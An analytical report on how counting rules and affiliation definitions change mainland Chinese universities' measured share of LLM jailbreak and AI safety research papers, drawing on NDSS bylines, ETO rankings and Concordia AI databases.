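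Shared first authorship is a bigger difficulty for jailbreak papers. Two students who contributed equally may toss a coin to choose the order of their names. If one is in Beijing and the other in Boston, crediting only the first name gives the whole paper to one country by chance. Giving each student half the credit would solve this, but lists of accepted papers often don't show who shared first authorship. *MASTERKEY* marks its first two authors with the same symbol, which probably means equal contribution. Both are at Nanyang, so dividing the credit between them would make no difference.

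Company internships also affect first-author counting. A student who does the research at a company may list the university, the company or both. *CtPhishCapture*, an NDSS 2026 paper on cryptocurrency scams, has a first author who lists both Tsinghua and Baidu. If this author had listed only Baidu, first-author counting would not have credited the paper to a Chinese university. Whole counting still would have, since several other authors are at Tsinghua. A first-author count of universities alone is therefore likely to miss some student research, while a count by country would usually be unaffected unless the company is abroad.

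Last-author counting is meant to show who led the group, obtained the funding and chose the subject. Concordia AI looks at last authors in its work on Chinese research groups. Last-author counting is arguably the most relevant rule for determining which country's laboratories have made jailbreaking a priority. It also handles internships better than first-author counting, as long as the student's university supervisor is listed last.

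The last author isn't always the project's leader. The last author may come from a company that provided data or computing power, or may be a partner from another institution who was listed last as a courtesy. *Beyond Jailbreak* is probably an example. Its last author is from TrustAI, but its third author, Baojun Liu of Tsinghua, seems more likely to have led the project, because Liu is the last author of another NDSS 2026 paper that *Beyond Jailbreak*'s first author also worked on. Counting *Beyond Jailbreak* as Chinese-led would raise Chinese universities' last-author share of the six papers from 50% to 67%.

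Three other papers at NDSS 2026 share a last author at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, but most of their authors are at Southeast University in Nanjing. The last author may well have supervised the work from abroad, but the bylines don't show who supervised it. Counting by last author probably understates the share of the conference's research that mainland universities led.

Counting each paper by its corresponding author could help in these cases, but conference papers identify this author less consistently than journal articles do, and the NDSS lists don't identify one at all. On *MASTERKEY*, a dagger beside the third author's name probably marks the corresponding author, who is at the University of New South Wales. If so, the paper would count as Australian, although five of its nine authors are in Singapore.

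Fractional counting is the best rule for dividing a fixed total among countries, because joint papers don't count twice and the shares add up to 100%. Hung calls it the gold standard for this purpose. Waltman and van Eck recommend it for comparing citation rates between fields, and their reasoning also applies to specialisation ratios. It also avoids the need to interpret first and last place in the author list.

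Fractional counting assumes that every author contributed equally, so a student who spent a year on a paper gets the same credit as a colleague who commented on a draft. Long author lists make this problem worse. If a team of two at a mainland university adds three minor collaborators from abroad, the university's credit falls from 1.0 to 0.4, although its researchers did just as much work. Fractional counting also takes the most effort, because it requires recording every affiliation of every author. A paper with eight authors may take several minutes instead of a few seconds.

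According to Gauffriau's review, the counting method could affect the results of about two thirds of a sample of 99 studies of publication data, and many such studies don't justify the method they use. In an earlier study, Gauffriau (2017) worked out researchers' arguments for their choices from 32 studies published in 2016.

Fractional counting can mean dividing credit for a paper equally among institutions or among authors. Hung describes the first method but gives an example of the second. In the example, four authors are in the United States, one is in China and one is in France, so China gets a sixth of the credit. If each country's authors worked at a single institution, dividing by institution would have given China a third.

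## Which organisations count as mainland Chinese universities

Every counting rule depends on which organisations count as mainland Chinese universities. Most are easy to classify, but *Bleeding Pathways* counts as a mainland university paper only because four of its authors list the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, which belongs to a research body. The table shows the mainland share of the six NDSS papers under four definitions.

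| Organisations counted | Whole | First author | Last author | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, including the Academy's | 100% | 83% | 50% | 56% |
| Universities, excluding the Academy's | 83% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| Universities and Academy institutes | 100% | 83% | 50% | 63% |
| All organisations in mainland China | 100% | 83% | 50% | 73% |

Excluding the Academy's university lowers every figure, while adding institutes and companies raises only the fractional share. None of the six papers has an author in Hong Kong or Macau, so examples of those cases need to come from other papers.

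### Hong Kong, Macau and the joint campuses

The definition excludes universities in Hong Kong and Macau, whose addresses are usually easy to recognise. Studies differ on whether Hong Kong institutions count as Chinese. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a study of NeurIPS authors by the American think tank MacroPolo, includes them. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately.

Adding Hong Kong's share to the mainland's double-counts any paper with authors in both places. Stanford HAI's 2025 count of 1,521 responsible AI papers includes 812 from China and 98 from Hong Kong. If every Hong Kong paper also had a mainland author, the combined share would be 53%. If none did, it would be 60%. The same overlap could inflate any total that includes Hong Kong's 7.7% at ICLR 2026.

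Several Hong Kong and foreign universities also have campuses on the mainland, such as the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in Guangzhou and New York University in Shanghai. The simplest rule is to go by location, because authors at these campuses work in mainland China. One objection is that some of the campuses award the parent university's degrees. MacroPolo assigned universities and companies to the place where they are headquartered, which would make a paper from New York University's Shanghai campus American.

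*Safety Misalignment* (NDSS 2025) has five authors at Tsinghua and one at the Guangzhou campus. Counting that campus as mainland Chinese changes only the paper's fractional credit, from 0.83 to 1. The NDSS 2026 paper on AI character platforms counts as Chinese only if the campus does, and counting it raises the Chinese share under the loosest definition of the topic from 54% to 62%.

A database that drops "Guangzhou" from "Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou)" will list the authors in Hong Kong. Even a complete address can be ambiguous. The Shenzhen Peking University–Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Medical Center is in a mainland city, but software could match its name to either university or to both.

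### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body with research institutes in many cities. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences grants degrees to students, who often work in these institutes. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson, 2019, revised 2021) reports that the Academy has more than 50,000 members and offers affiliations to leading Chinese scientists.

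The university fits the definition because it grants degrees and is in mainland China. Who runs it shouldn't matter. The University of Science and Technology of China also belongs to the Academy, and the National University of Defense Technology, which *Beyond Jailbreak* lists as the affiliation of two authors, belongs to the military. Few people would leave either out of a list of Chinese universities.

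Including the Academy's university and excluding its institutes seems the most consistent choice. A byline may name the university only because a student enrolled there, even though the research took place at an institute, and this is a reasonable argument for excluding it. But students at other universities also work in outside laboratories, and nobody removes their universities from the count.

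The decision could noticeably change a large count. The Academy's university was the fourth most common author affiliation on accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, behind Tsinghua, Google and Peking University, according to AI World data in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Excluding it would remove only the papers with no author at another mainland university, and the ranking doesn't show how many such papers there are.

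Excluding the institutes also has a drawback, because the count then depends on whether authors doing the same kind of work mention the university. At NDSS 2025, the exclusion left out eight papers with Academy authors.

### The byline of a jailbreak survey

The jailbreak research survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows how one decision affects the count under different rules. Three of its five authors, Yanxu Mao, Tiehan Cui and Datao You, are at Henan University in Kaifeng. The other two, Peipei Liu and Hongsong Zhu, each list both the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering and the School of Cyberspace Security at the Academy's university.

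Under fractional counting each author has a fifth of the paper. Liu and Zhu divide their fifths equally between the institute and the university, so universities get:

3/5 + 2 × (1/5 × 1/2) = 4/5

If the Academy's university doesn't count, only the Henan authors' 3/5 remains. If the institute counts as well, universities get the whole paper.

| What counts besides Henan University | Whole | First author | Last author | Corresponding author | Fractional |
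|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Academy's university | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The university and the institute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Whole counting and first-author counting both include the paper, whether or not the Academy's university qualifies, because of Henan University. Mao and Cui share first authorship, but both are at Henan, so dividing the credit between them would not change the result. Counting by corresponding author (Liu) or last author (Zhu) would include the paper only if the Academy's university qualifies. A stricter version would give half a point for an author with two addresses, only one of which is a university.

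When an author lists several addresses, some studies count only the first. Hottenrott and colleagues treat the first address as the author's main affiliation when they assign a home country. Liu and Zhu both list the institute first, so this method would give universities 3/5 of the credit for the survey even if the Academy's university counted.

Email addresses don't identify universities reliably here. The Henan authors use their university's addresses, but Zhu uses the institute's and Liu uses a commercial provider's, so going by email would miss the Academy's university.

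### State-backed and company laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen are large state-backed research organisations, not universities. A paper from either counts only if an author also lists a mainland Chinese university. The same rule should apply to other countries, so a paper written only at an American government laboratory wouldn't count as American university research.

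Papers that come only from these laboratories can still affect the denominator. Suppose a conference has 100 jailbreak papers, of which 50 have an author at a mainland university and another six come only from Chinese state-backed laboratories. The universities' share is 50%. It would be 56% if the laboratories counted as universities, and 53% if the count covered only university research and so excluded the six papers. No published figure shows how many jailbreak papers come only from these laboratories.

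Automatic classification is unlikely to settle such cases. ETO labels organisations as education, company, nonprofit or government, with no separate label for research institutes. It takes the labels from a public registry and doesn't label organisations missing from that registry.

Company laboratories aren't universities either, but many of their authors are university students on internships. For example, Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing wrote the paper that introduced ResNet, a design for image-recognition systems. It is the most cited research of this century, according to a *Nature* count reported in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Two of the four authors were doctoral students at mainland universities, but the byline lists only Microsoft Research.

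A count of university papers would therefore exclude ResNet. A count by country would assign it to China if based on location, or to the United States if based on headquarters. If just one of the students had also listed a mainland university, whole counting would have credited mainland universities with the entire paper, and fractional counting with an eighth of it.

Looking up each intern's university would correct some of these omissions, but only for students with public profiles that include dates. It would also be hard to do equally well for every country. Following the printed byline is probably better, even though it misses some student research.

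### Authors with two affiliations

Double affiliations are common enough to affect large counts. Hottenrott and colleagues studied 22 million journal articles from 1996 to 2019 and found that the share with at least one author who had more than one affiliation rose from 15% in 2001 to 32% in 2019. In computer science it rose from 9% to 25%. About half of all multiple affiliations combined two universities or a university and a research institute, as in the Mao survey.

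They also show how these affiliations can change a ranking. Suppose a university has four researchers, a college three and an institute two, and each researcher publishes one article. If two of the university's researchers add the institute to their bylines, the institute's total doubles to four and it overtakes the college, although nobody has done more research. Splitting each double affiliation equally would give all three organisations a total of three.

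Some universities have an incentive to encourage multiple affiliations, because these can improve the publication record on which their funding depends. Hottenrott and colleagues found that multiple affiliations became more common in most of the 17 countries that introduced competitive funding for leading universities. In China the increase was two to three percentage points larger than in countries without such programmes, though the programmes may not have caused all of it.

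About a quarter of multiple affiliations involve more than one country, and China is the most common foreign partner for researchers based in the United States. Under whole counting, a paper counts as Chinese even if its only link to China is one professor with a main post in Boston and a second in Shanghai. Fractional counting gives the Shanghai university half of that author's credit, which may still be too much for a visiting post.

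Company affiliations were rare in the data from Hottenrott and colleagues, even in computer science, though some small companies may have gone unrecognised. Company affiliations may be more common in current AI research. According to AI World, many leading authors at NeurIPS 2025 combined university posts with research jobs at major AI companies. The data covers journals and ends before the growth of language-model research, so its 25% figure is only a rough guide to the ten conferences.

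### Workplace, education and nationality

An affiliation shows where someone works or studies, not where they come from, and China's share of researchers is very different depending on which is counted. The best evidence is the Carnegie Endowment's September 2026 study *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Of these researchers, 41% work in China and 34% in the United States. Judged by where they took their first degree, 57% come from China and 13% from the United States.

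The gap comes mostly from researchers who studied in China and then left. Of every 100 authors, 57 took their first degree in China. About 39 of them work there, and the other 18 work abroad. Only about two of the 41 authors who work in China took their first degree elsewhere. Roughly two thirds of the authors who work in the United States took their first degree in another country.

Counting authors by where they studied instead of where they work would therefore add about 16 percentage points to China's share. This shows how large an error the wrong definition can produce, but the figures can't serve as a base share for jailbreak papers because they cover people instead of papers and include companies as well as universities.

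The error from counting authors by where they studied also changes over time. In 2022, 27% of authors worked in China and 46% had studied there, a gap of 19 points. The proportion of Chinese-educated authors who work in China has since risen from 57% to 69%. Part of this rise may be due to the 2022 study's much smaller sample, but a count by education would probably have understated how quickly research at Chinese institutions was growing.

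Even studies of where the same conference's authors started out can give different results. An analysis by *The Economist*, also reported by 凤凰网, found that 51% of NeurIPS 2025 authors started out in China, six points below the Carnegie figure. The two studies may have used different samples or treated missing education records differently.

A first degree doesn't establish nationality either. In an earlier study of NeurIPS 2019 authors, Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it only a rough proxy for country of origin. A Chinese citizen with a first degree from Toronto would count as Canadian, and a Malaysian with one from Beijing would count as Chinese. Bylines don't list citizenship, so a count of papers can't measure it.

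ETO states that its figures go by workplace, and Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) uses the same rule. Public discussion often mixes workplace with ancestry. For example, one person quoted by the South China Morning Post about ICLR 2026 suggested grouping mainland China with Hong Kong and Singapore, then adding Chinese-American researchers. Among the six NDSS papers, adding one Singaporean university, Nanyang Technological University, to the Chinese count would raise the last-author share from 50% to 83%.

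### Why surnames don't work

Surnames are the easiest data to get, since many conference lists give authors' names without affiliations. In 2019, MacroPolo used them only as a starting point. It found 1,087 people with Chinese surnames among the 3,824 authors at NeurIPS 2018, then looked up the education and workplaces of a random sample of 69. From this sample, it estimated that 955 authors were Chinese-born, and that 33% of them worked at Chinese institutions and 59% at American ones.

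China's share of the conference's authors would therefore be 28% by surname, 25% by birth and only about 8% by workplace. The workplace figure leaves out people at Chinese institutions who weren't born in China, but it would take a great many of them to close the gap. The sample was small, but its margin of error of about eight points is far too small to explain the difference.

The error from relying on surnames would be smaller now because more Chinese-educated researchers stay in China. A correction that worked in 2018 would therefore be badly wrong in 2025, and it might not suit jailbreak research in either year. Surnames also can't distinguish universities from companies, or mainland China from Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore.

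### Errors in publication databases

Any definition of a mainland Chinese university can only be applied reliably if affiliations are recorded correctly, and recent data often omits them. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined more than 13 million journal articles published since 2018. In the September 2025 version of OpenAlex, 95% of articles from 2023 listed an institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. In the next version, the figures were 84% and 54%.

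Jahn attributes the decline partly to publishers that don't send affiliations to Crossref, the organisation that registers most journal articles, and partly to technical problems in OpenAlex. Crossref's *insights from a roundtable on author affiliation metadata* reports that one in three journal articles from 2023 and 2024 has affiliation data. Some gaps may be temporary. When Jahn rechecked 500 articles from the publisher Elsevier that had lacked affiliations, about a quarter had gained them.

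Uneven gaps in affiliation data can change a country's share considerably. Suppose half of all papers are Chinese, and a database has affiliations for 50% of the Chinese papers and 72% of the others. It would cover 61% of papers overall, but China's share of the papers with known affiliations would be 41% instead of 50%. Poleg and Hung both used OpenAlex to estimate China's share of AI research in 2025, so their figures may be too high or too low for this reason.

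Most of the evidence on these gaps concerns journals. For instance, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) evaluated OpenAlex's coverage of Chinese-language journals, whereas the ten conferences publish in English. There seems to be no comparable study of the conferences.

When a paper lists an affiliation, software still has to recognise it. Authors and publishers have written the University of British Columbia's name and address in almost 200,000 different ways, according to OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*. OpenAlex reports that, for most academic institutions, its software finds more than 90% of the correct links between papers and institutions, and more than 98% of the links it makes are correct. At exactly those rates, a university with 100 papers would be credited with about 92, including about two that aren't its own.

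Some mainland Chinese universities share an English name with a university elsewhere. There is a Northeastern University in Shenyang and another in Boston, and a Soochow University in Suzhou and another in Taipei. A person can usually tell them apart by the city or email address, but not from a list that gives only the university's name.

The software performs worse on companies and small institutes, which often have short names and few papers to learn from. OpenAlex checked 192 organisations on government watch lists and removed 6,191 false matches, about 0.25% of the address variants it examined. In one case, the software had linked a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese organisation because both names contained words like "system equipment". Such errors are rare overall, but a single error could easily change a result based on six papers.

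Databases can also miscount papers when an organisation has sub-units. OpenAlex advises institutions with missing papers to check whether the public registry lists their alternative names and main sub-units. A missing campus can lower its university's count but rarely affects the country's total. The Academy is an exception, because if a database merges the Academy's university into the parent body, *Bleeding Pathways* could drop out of a count of university papers.

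Authors also sometimes move to another organisation between a preprint and the conference version. ETO credits an article to the organisation its author listed at the time, even if the author later moves. But it also merges versions of a paper and combines their author data, so if a student listed Zhejiang University on the preprint and Stanford on the conference version, ETO might credit both. Using only the first page of the conference version avoids this, though the student may have done most of the work at Zhejiang.

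## Which universities publish most

Tsinghua University, in Beijing, ranks first among mainland universities in both attack research and AI safety, the wider fields that jailbreak research belongs to. It leads both fields whether the count includes all articles or only highly cited ones. There is much less evidence on jailbreak papers alone. Affiliations have been checked only for the six NDSS papers, of which Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, has two and Tsinghua has one.

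### ETO's rankings of organisations

ETO lists the ten organisations with the most articles in each field, using the same whole counting as for countries. The table combines four of these lists, all for 2019 to 2024. A dash means an organisation is outside the top ten.

| Organisation | Attack articles | Attack, highly cited | Safety articles | Safety, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 545 | 88 | 494 | 83 |
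| Tsinghua | 384 | 89 | 588 | 145 |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 355 | 49 | – | – |
| Zhejiang | 341 | 67 | – | – |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | 285 | – | – | – |
| Nanyang (Singapore) | 282 | 71 | – | 75 |
| Xidian | 227 | 48 | – | – |
| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | 219 | – | – | – |
| Peking | 218 | 47 | – | – |
| Wuhan | 204 | 50 | – | – |
| Huazhong | – | 49 | – | – |
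| Peng Cheng Laboratory | – | 48 | – | – |
| Carnegie Mellon (US) | – | – | 646 | 126 |

Tsinghua and the Academy are the only mainland organisations in all four columns. Their order varies by column, since the Academy has 161 more attack articles than Tsinghua but one fewer that is highly cited. If the Academy's institutes don't count as a university, Tsinghua is the leading mainland university in all four.

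No other mainland university ranks as consistently across the lists as Tsinghua. Zhejiang is third among mainland universities by attack articles and second by highly cited attack articles, but it is not among the ten organisations with the most safety articles. The tenth has 326, so Zhejiang has at most that many, a little over half of Tsinghua's total. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is fourth among mainland universities by attack articles but is not on the highly cited list. At most 16% of its attack articles are highly cited, compared with 23% at Tsinghua and 25% at Wuhan.

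Nine of the ten organisations with the most attack articles are Chinese, and none is American. But American organisations contributed to 26% of the highly cited attack articles, so American research must be spread over many institutions. The ranking therefore makes China look more dominant than it is.

Chinese attack research is widely spread too. At most a quarter of China's 8,984 attack articles have an author at any of the eight mainland universities on ETO's main attack list. The eight universities' totals add up to 2,233, but this counts some articles twice because they have authors at two of the eight. Safety research is more concentrated. Tsinghua contributed to 9% of the Chinese safety articles in ETO's count and 16% of the highly cited ones, compared with 4% of the attack articles.

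### Concordia AI's list of research groups

ETO's lists cover every kind of attack and use a very broad definition of safety. Concordia AI's database is closer to jailbreaking because it includes only papers about frontier models, mostly large general-purpose models plus some AI models for science. *The State of AI Safety in China* used the papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024 with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". Jailbreak papers belong to its robustness category, where the examples include work from Tsinghua on attacking systems of several AI agents.

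To find out who leads this research, Concordia AI recorded each paper's last two or three authors, whom it calls anchor authors, because it considered them likely to have guided the work. It listed the eleven groups that had at least one researcher who was an anchor author on three or more papers. Most were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Tsinghua, Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong had two each, and Fudan had one. The others included Shanghai AI Laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia and a team at the Chinese company ByteDance.

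Of the six NDSS papers, three have a last author at a mainland university, four have one among the last two authors, and five have one among the last three. The fifth paper is *MASTERKEY*, where a Huazhong researcher is third from last. Checking the last three authors can still miss a project's leader. Baojun Liu, who probably led *Beyond Jailbreak*, is third of its seven authors.

The list also uses a broader definition of a Chinese group than a count of mainland universities would. Concordia AI says researchers based in the United States did the ByteDance team's safety work, and the papers it highlights include one led from the University of Hong Kong.

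Concordia AI counted about 130 papers over 13 months, averaging six a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six. The number of key groups fell from 13 in its October 2023 report to 11, but only because Concordia AI raised the minimum to three recent papers and merged two Tsinghua groups led by the same professor, Huang Minlie.

The database has only Chinese papers, so these figures can't show China's share of the world's papers. Fifteen Chinese papers in a month would be 50% of a world total of 30 but 15% of a total of 100. The database also includes preprints that never reached a conference.

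### What changed by 2026

*AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of 2024, extended the database to mid-December of that year. It reported about seven papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, and listed 24 key groups, up from 11. Most of the new groups were university laboratories, though the number of company laboratories rose from two to five.

Concordia AI suggests that the doubling could mean more researchers are making frontier safety their main focus, since monthly output held steady during 2024. It could also reflect a longer counting period. If the three papers could come from any time since April 2023, researchers had 20 months to reach the threshold instead of 13. The database roughly doubled over the same period, from about 130 papers to about 270, so the number of groups would probably have grown a lot even if nobody had changed focus.

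The 2026 edition of the full report came out on 14 July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the report's main figures.

| Period | Papers a month | Key groups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | 13 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 |
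| 2024 | 18 | 24 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | – |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The last two rows each cover a single month, while the others are averages. A single month can be unusually high or low because of conference deadlines. Even so, output had clearly grown several times over since 2023. The number of groups barely rose after 2024, which could mean that established groups wrote most of the additional papers or that Concordia AI again raised its threshold for including a group.

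Universities make up 20 of the 28 groups. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article about an index of AI research, similarly describes universities and public research institutes as the backbone of Chinese AI as a whole, with leading companies and new kinds of laboratory gaining concentrated influence. One such laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory, co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's database, according to EconoTimes.

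China's share of safety research may not have risen even though its output grew. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that the three machine-learning conferences averaged about 80 safety papers per meeting in 2023 and 2024 and about 350 from 2025 onwards, more than four times as many. Chinese output in Concordia AI's database rose from about 13 papers a month in 2023 and 2024 to between 36 and 57 in the two later months, roughly three to four times as many. The comparison is rough because the two sources define safety differently and conference papers appear later than preprints.

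### A tally of the jailbreak papers

The NDSS bylines are the only ones complete enough to credit individual universities. Each column below uses one of the counting rules.

| University | Whole | First author | Last author | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Tsinghua | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| University of Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Southeast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
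| National University of Defense Technology | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Huazhong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

ACL 2025 and ICLR 2026 have added nothing to the tally so far, because only one of their 17 or more matching papers has a known origin: *JailbreakRadar*, from Germany. Under whole counting, Tsinghua would overtake Zhejiang if just two of the other papers have a Tsinghua author and none has a Zhejiang author.

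Some of the top universities also appear in ETO's attack lists. Zhejiang, Tsinghua and the Academy's university are the three leading mainland universities by attack articles, and Huazhong is on the highly cited list. The overlap with Concordia AI's groups is much smaller. Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong had five of the 11 groups in 2024 but none of the six NDSS papers. Concordia AI added four groups that year and singled out eight for their research honours, and none of these are at Zhejiang.

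The two lists most likely differ because NDSS attracts computer security researchers, whereas Concordia AI found more papers on alignment (making a model's behaviour beneficial) than on any other subject. A list drawn from ACL and ICLR papers could easily be closer to Concordia AI's. With so few papers, though, the difference could also be due to chance.

Nanyang Technological University in Singapore ties with Zhejiang under both whole and last-author counting, with two of the six NDSS papers and the last author on both. It also ranks third on ETO's highly cited attack list. A ranking of mainland universities alone therefore omits one of the most important partners in this research.

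### Why small gaps mean little

Zhejiang's lead of one paper does not show that it does more jailbreak research than Tsinghua. If six papers each came at random from one of 20 equally productive universities, the top-ranked university would have at least two papers 56% of the time.

As a rule of thumb for larger counts, a gap between two universities stands out from chance only if it is more than about twice the square root of their combined number of papers. The gap between 12 papers and 10 is too small by this test, as is the gap between 20 and 10. The gap between 30 and 15 is just large enough.

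The same test applies to ETO's rankings, where the numbers look more solid. Tsinghua leads Zhejiang by 43 articles in attack research, less than the roughly 54 the test requires. In safety research, it leads every other mainland university by at least 262 articles, far more than chance would produce. Lower on the highly cited attack list, Huazhong, the Academy's university, Xidian, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University are within two articles of each other, so software that misses a few affiliations could put them in any order.

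### What a university's total hides

Large universities publish more on almost everything. Tsinghua had about 6% of the papers at ICLR 2026, so it would be expected to have about 6% of the jailbreak papers there even with no special interest in jailbreaking. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* names Tsinghua, Nanyang, Zhejiang and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as leading institutions for all language-model papers by 2024. Three of the four have an author on at least one of the six NDSS jailbreak papers.

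Adjusting for how many papers each university publishes overall can reverse the ranking. If Tsinghua had six of the 100 jailbreak papers at a conference and 6% of all papers there, its specialisation ratio would be 1. A smaller university with three of the jailbreak papers and 1% of all papers would have a ratio of 3. Calculating these ratios reliably for real universities would take far more jailbreak papers than anyone has checked, since a single paper could double a small university's ratio.

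One group can also account for a university's whole total. Kui Ren is an author of both Zhejiang papers at NDSS, so Zhejiang's first place may reflect a single team's success in one year. If Ren moved to another university, the ranking could change. Tsinghua's work is divided among more teams. Concordia AI listed two Tsinghua groups in 2024, its jailbreaking example came from another, and a fourth name, Baojun Liu, appears on a paper at NDSS. A university's total doesn't show whether four papers came from one group or four, but a university with four groups would probably be less affected by any one departure.

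Shared papers also inflate the totals, because whole counting gives each university full credit for a joint paper. *Beyond Jailbreak* counts once for Tsinghua and once for the National University of Defense Technology, and the six NDSS papers produce seven credits for mainland universities. Caixin reports that about 60% of AI papers have authors at more than one institution and that 29.9% involve institutions in different countries. If both figures are shares of all papers, about 30% are joint papers within one country.

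The overlap is probably largest between the Academy and its university, because the same researchers often list both. The Academy has 545 attack articles and the university has 355, but together they could have anywhere from 545 to 900 different articles. Adding the two totals would therefore overstate their combined output, perhaps by several hundred. Fractional counting avoids this, but ETO doesn't publish fractional totals for organisations.
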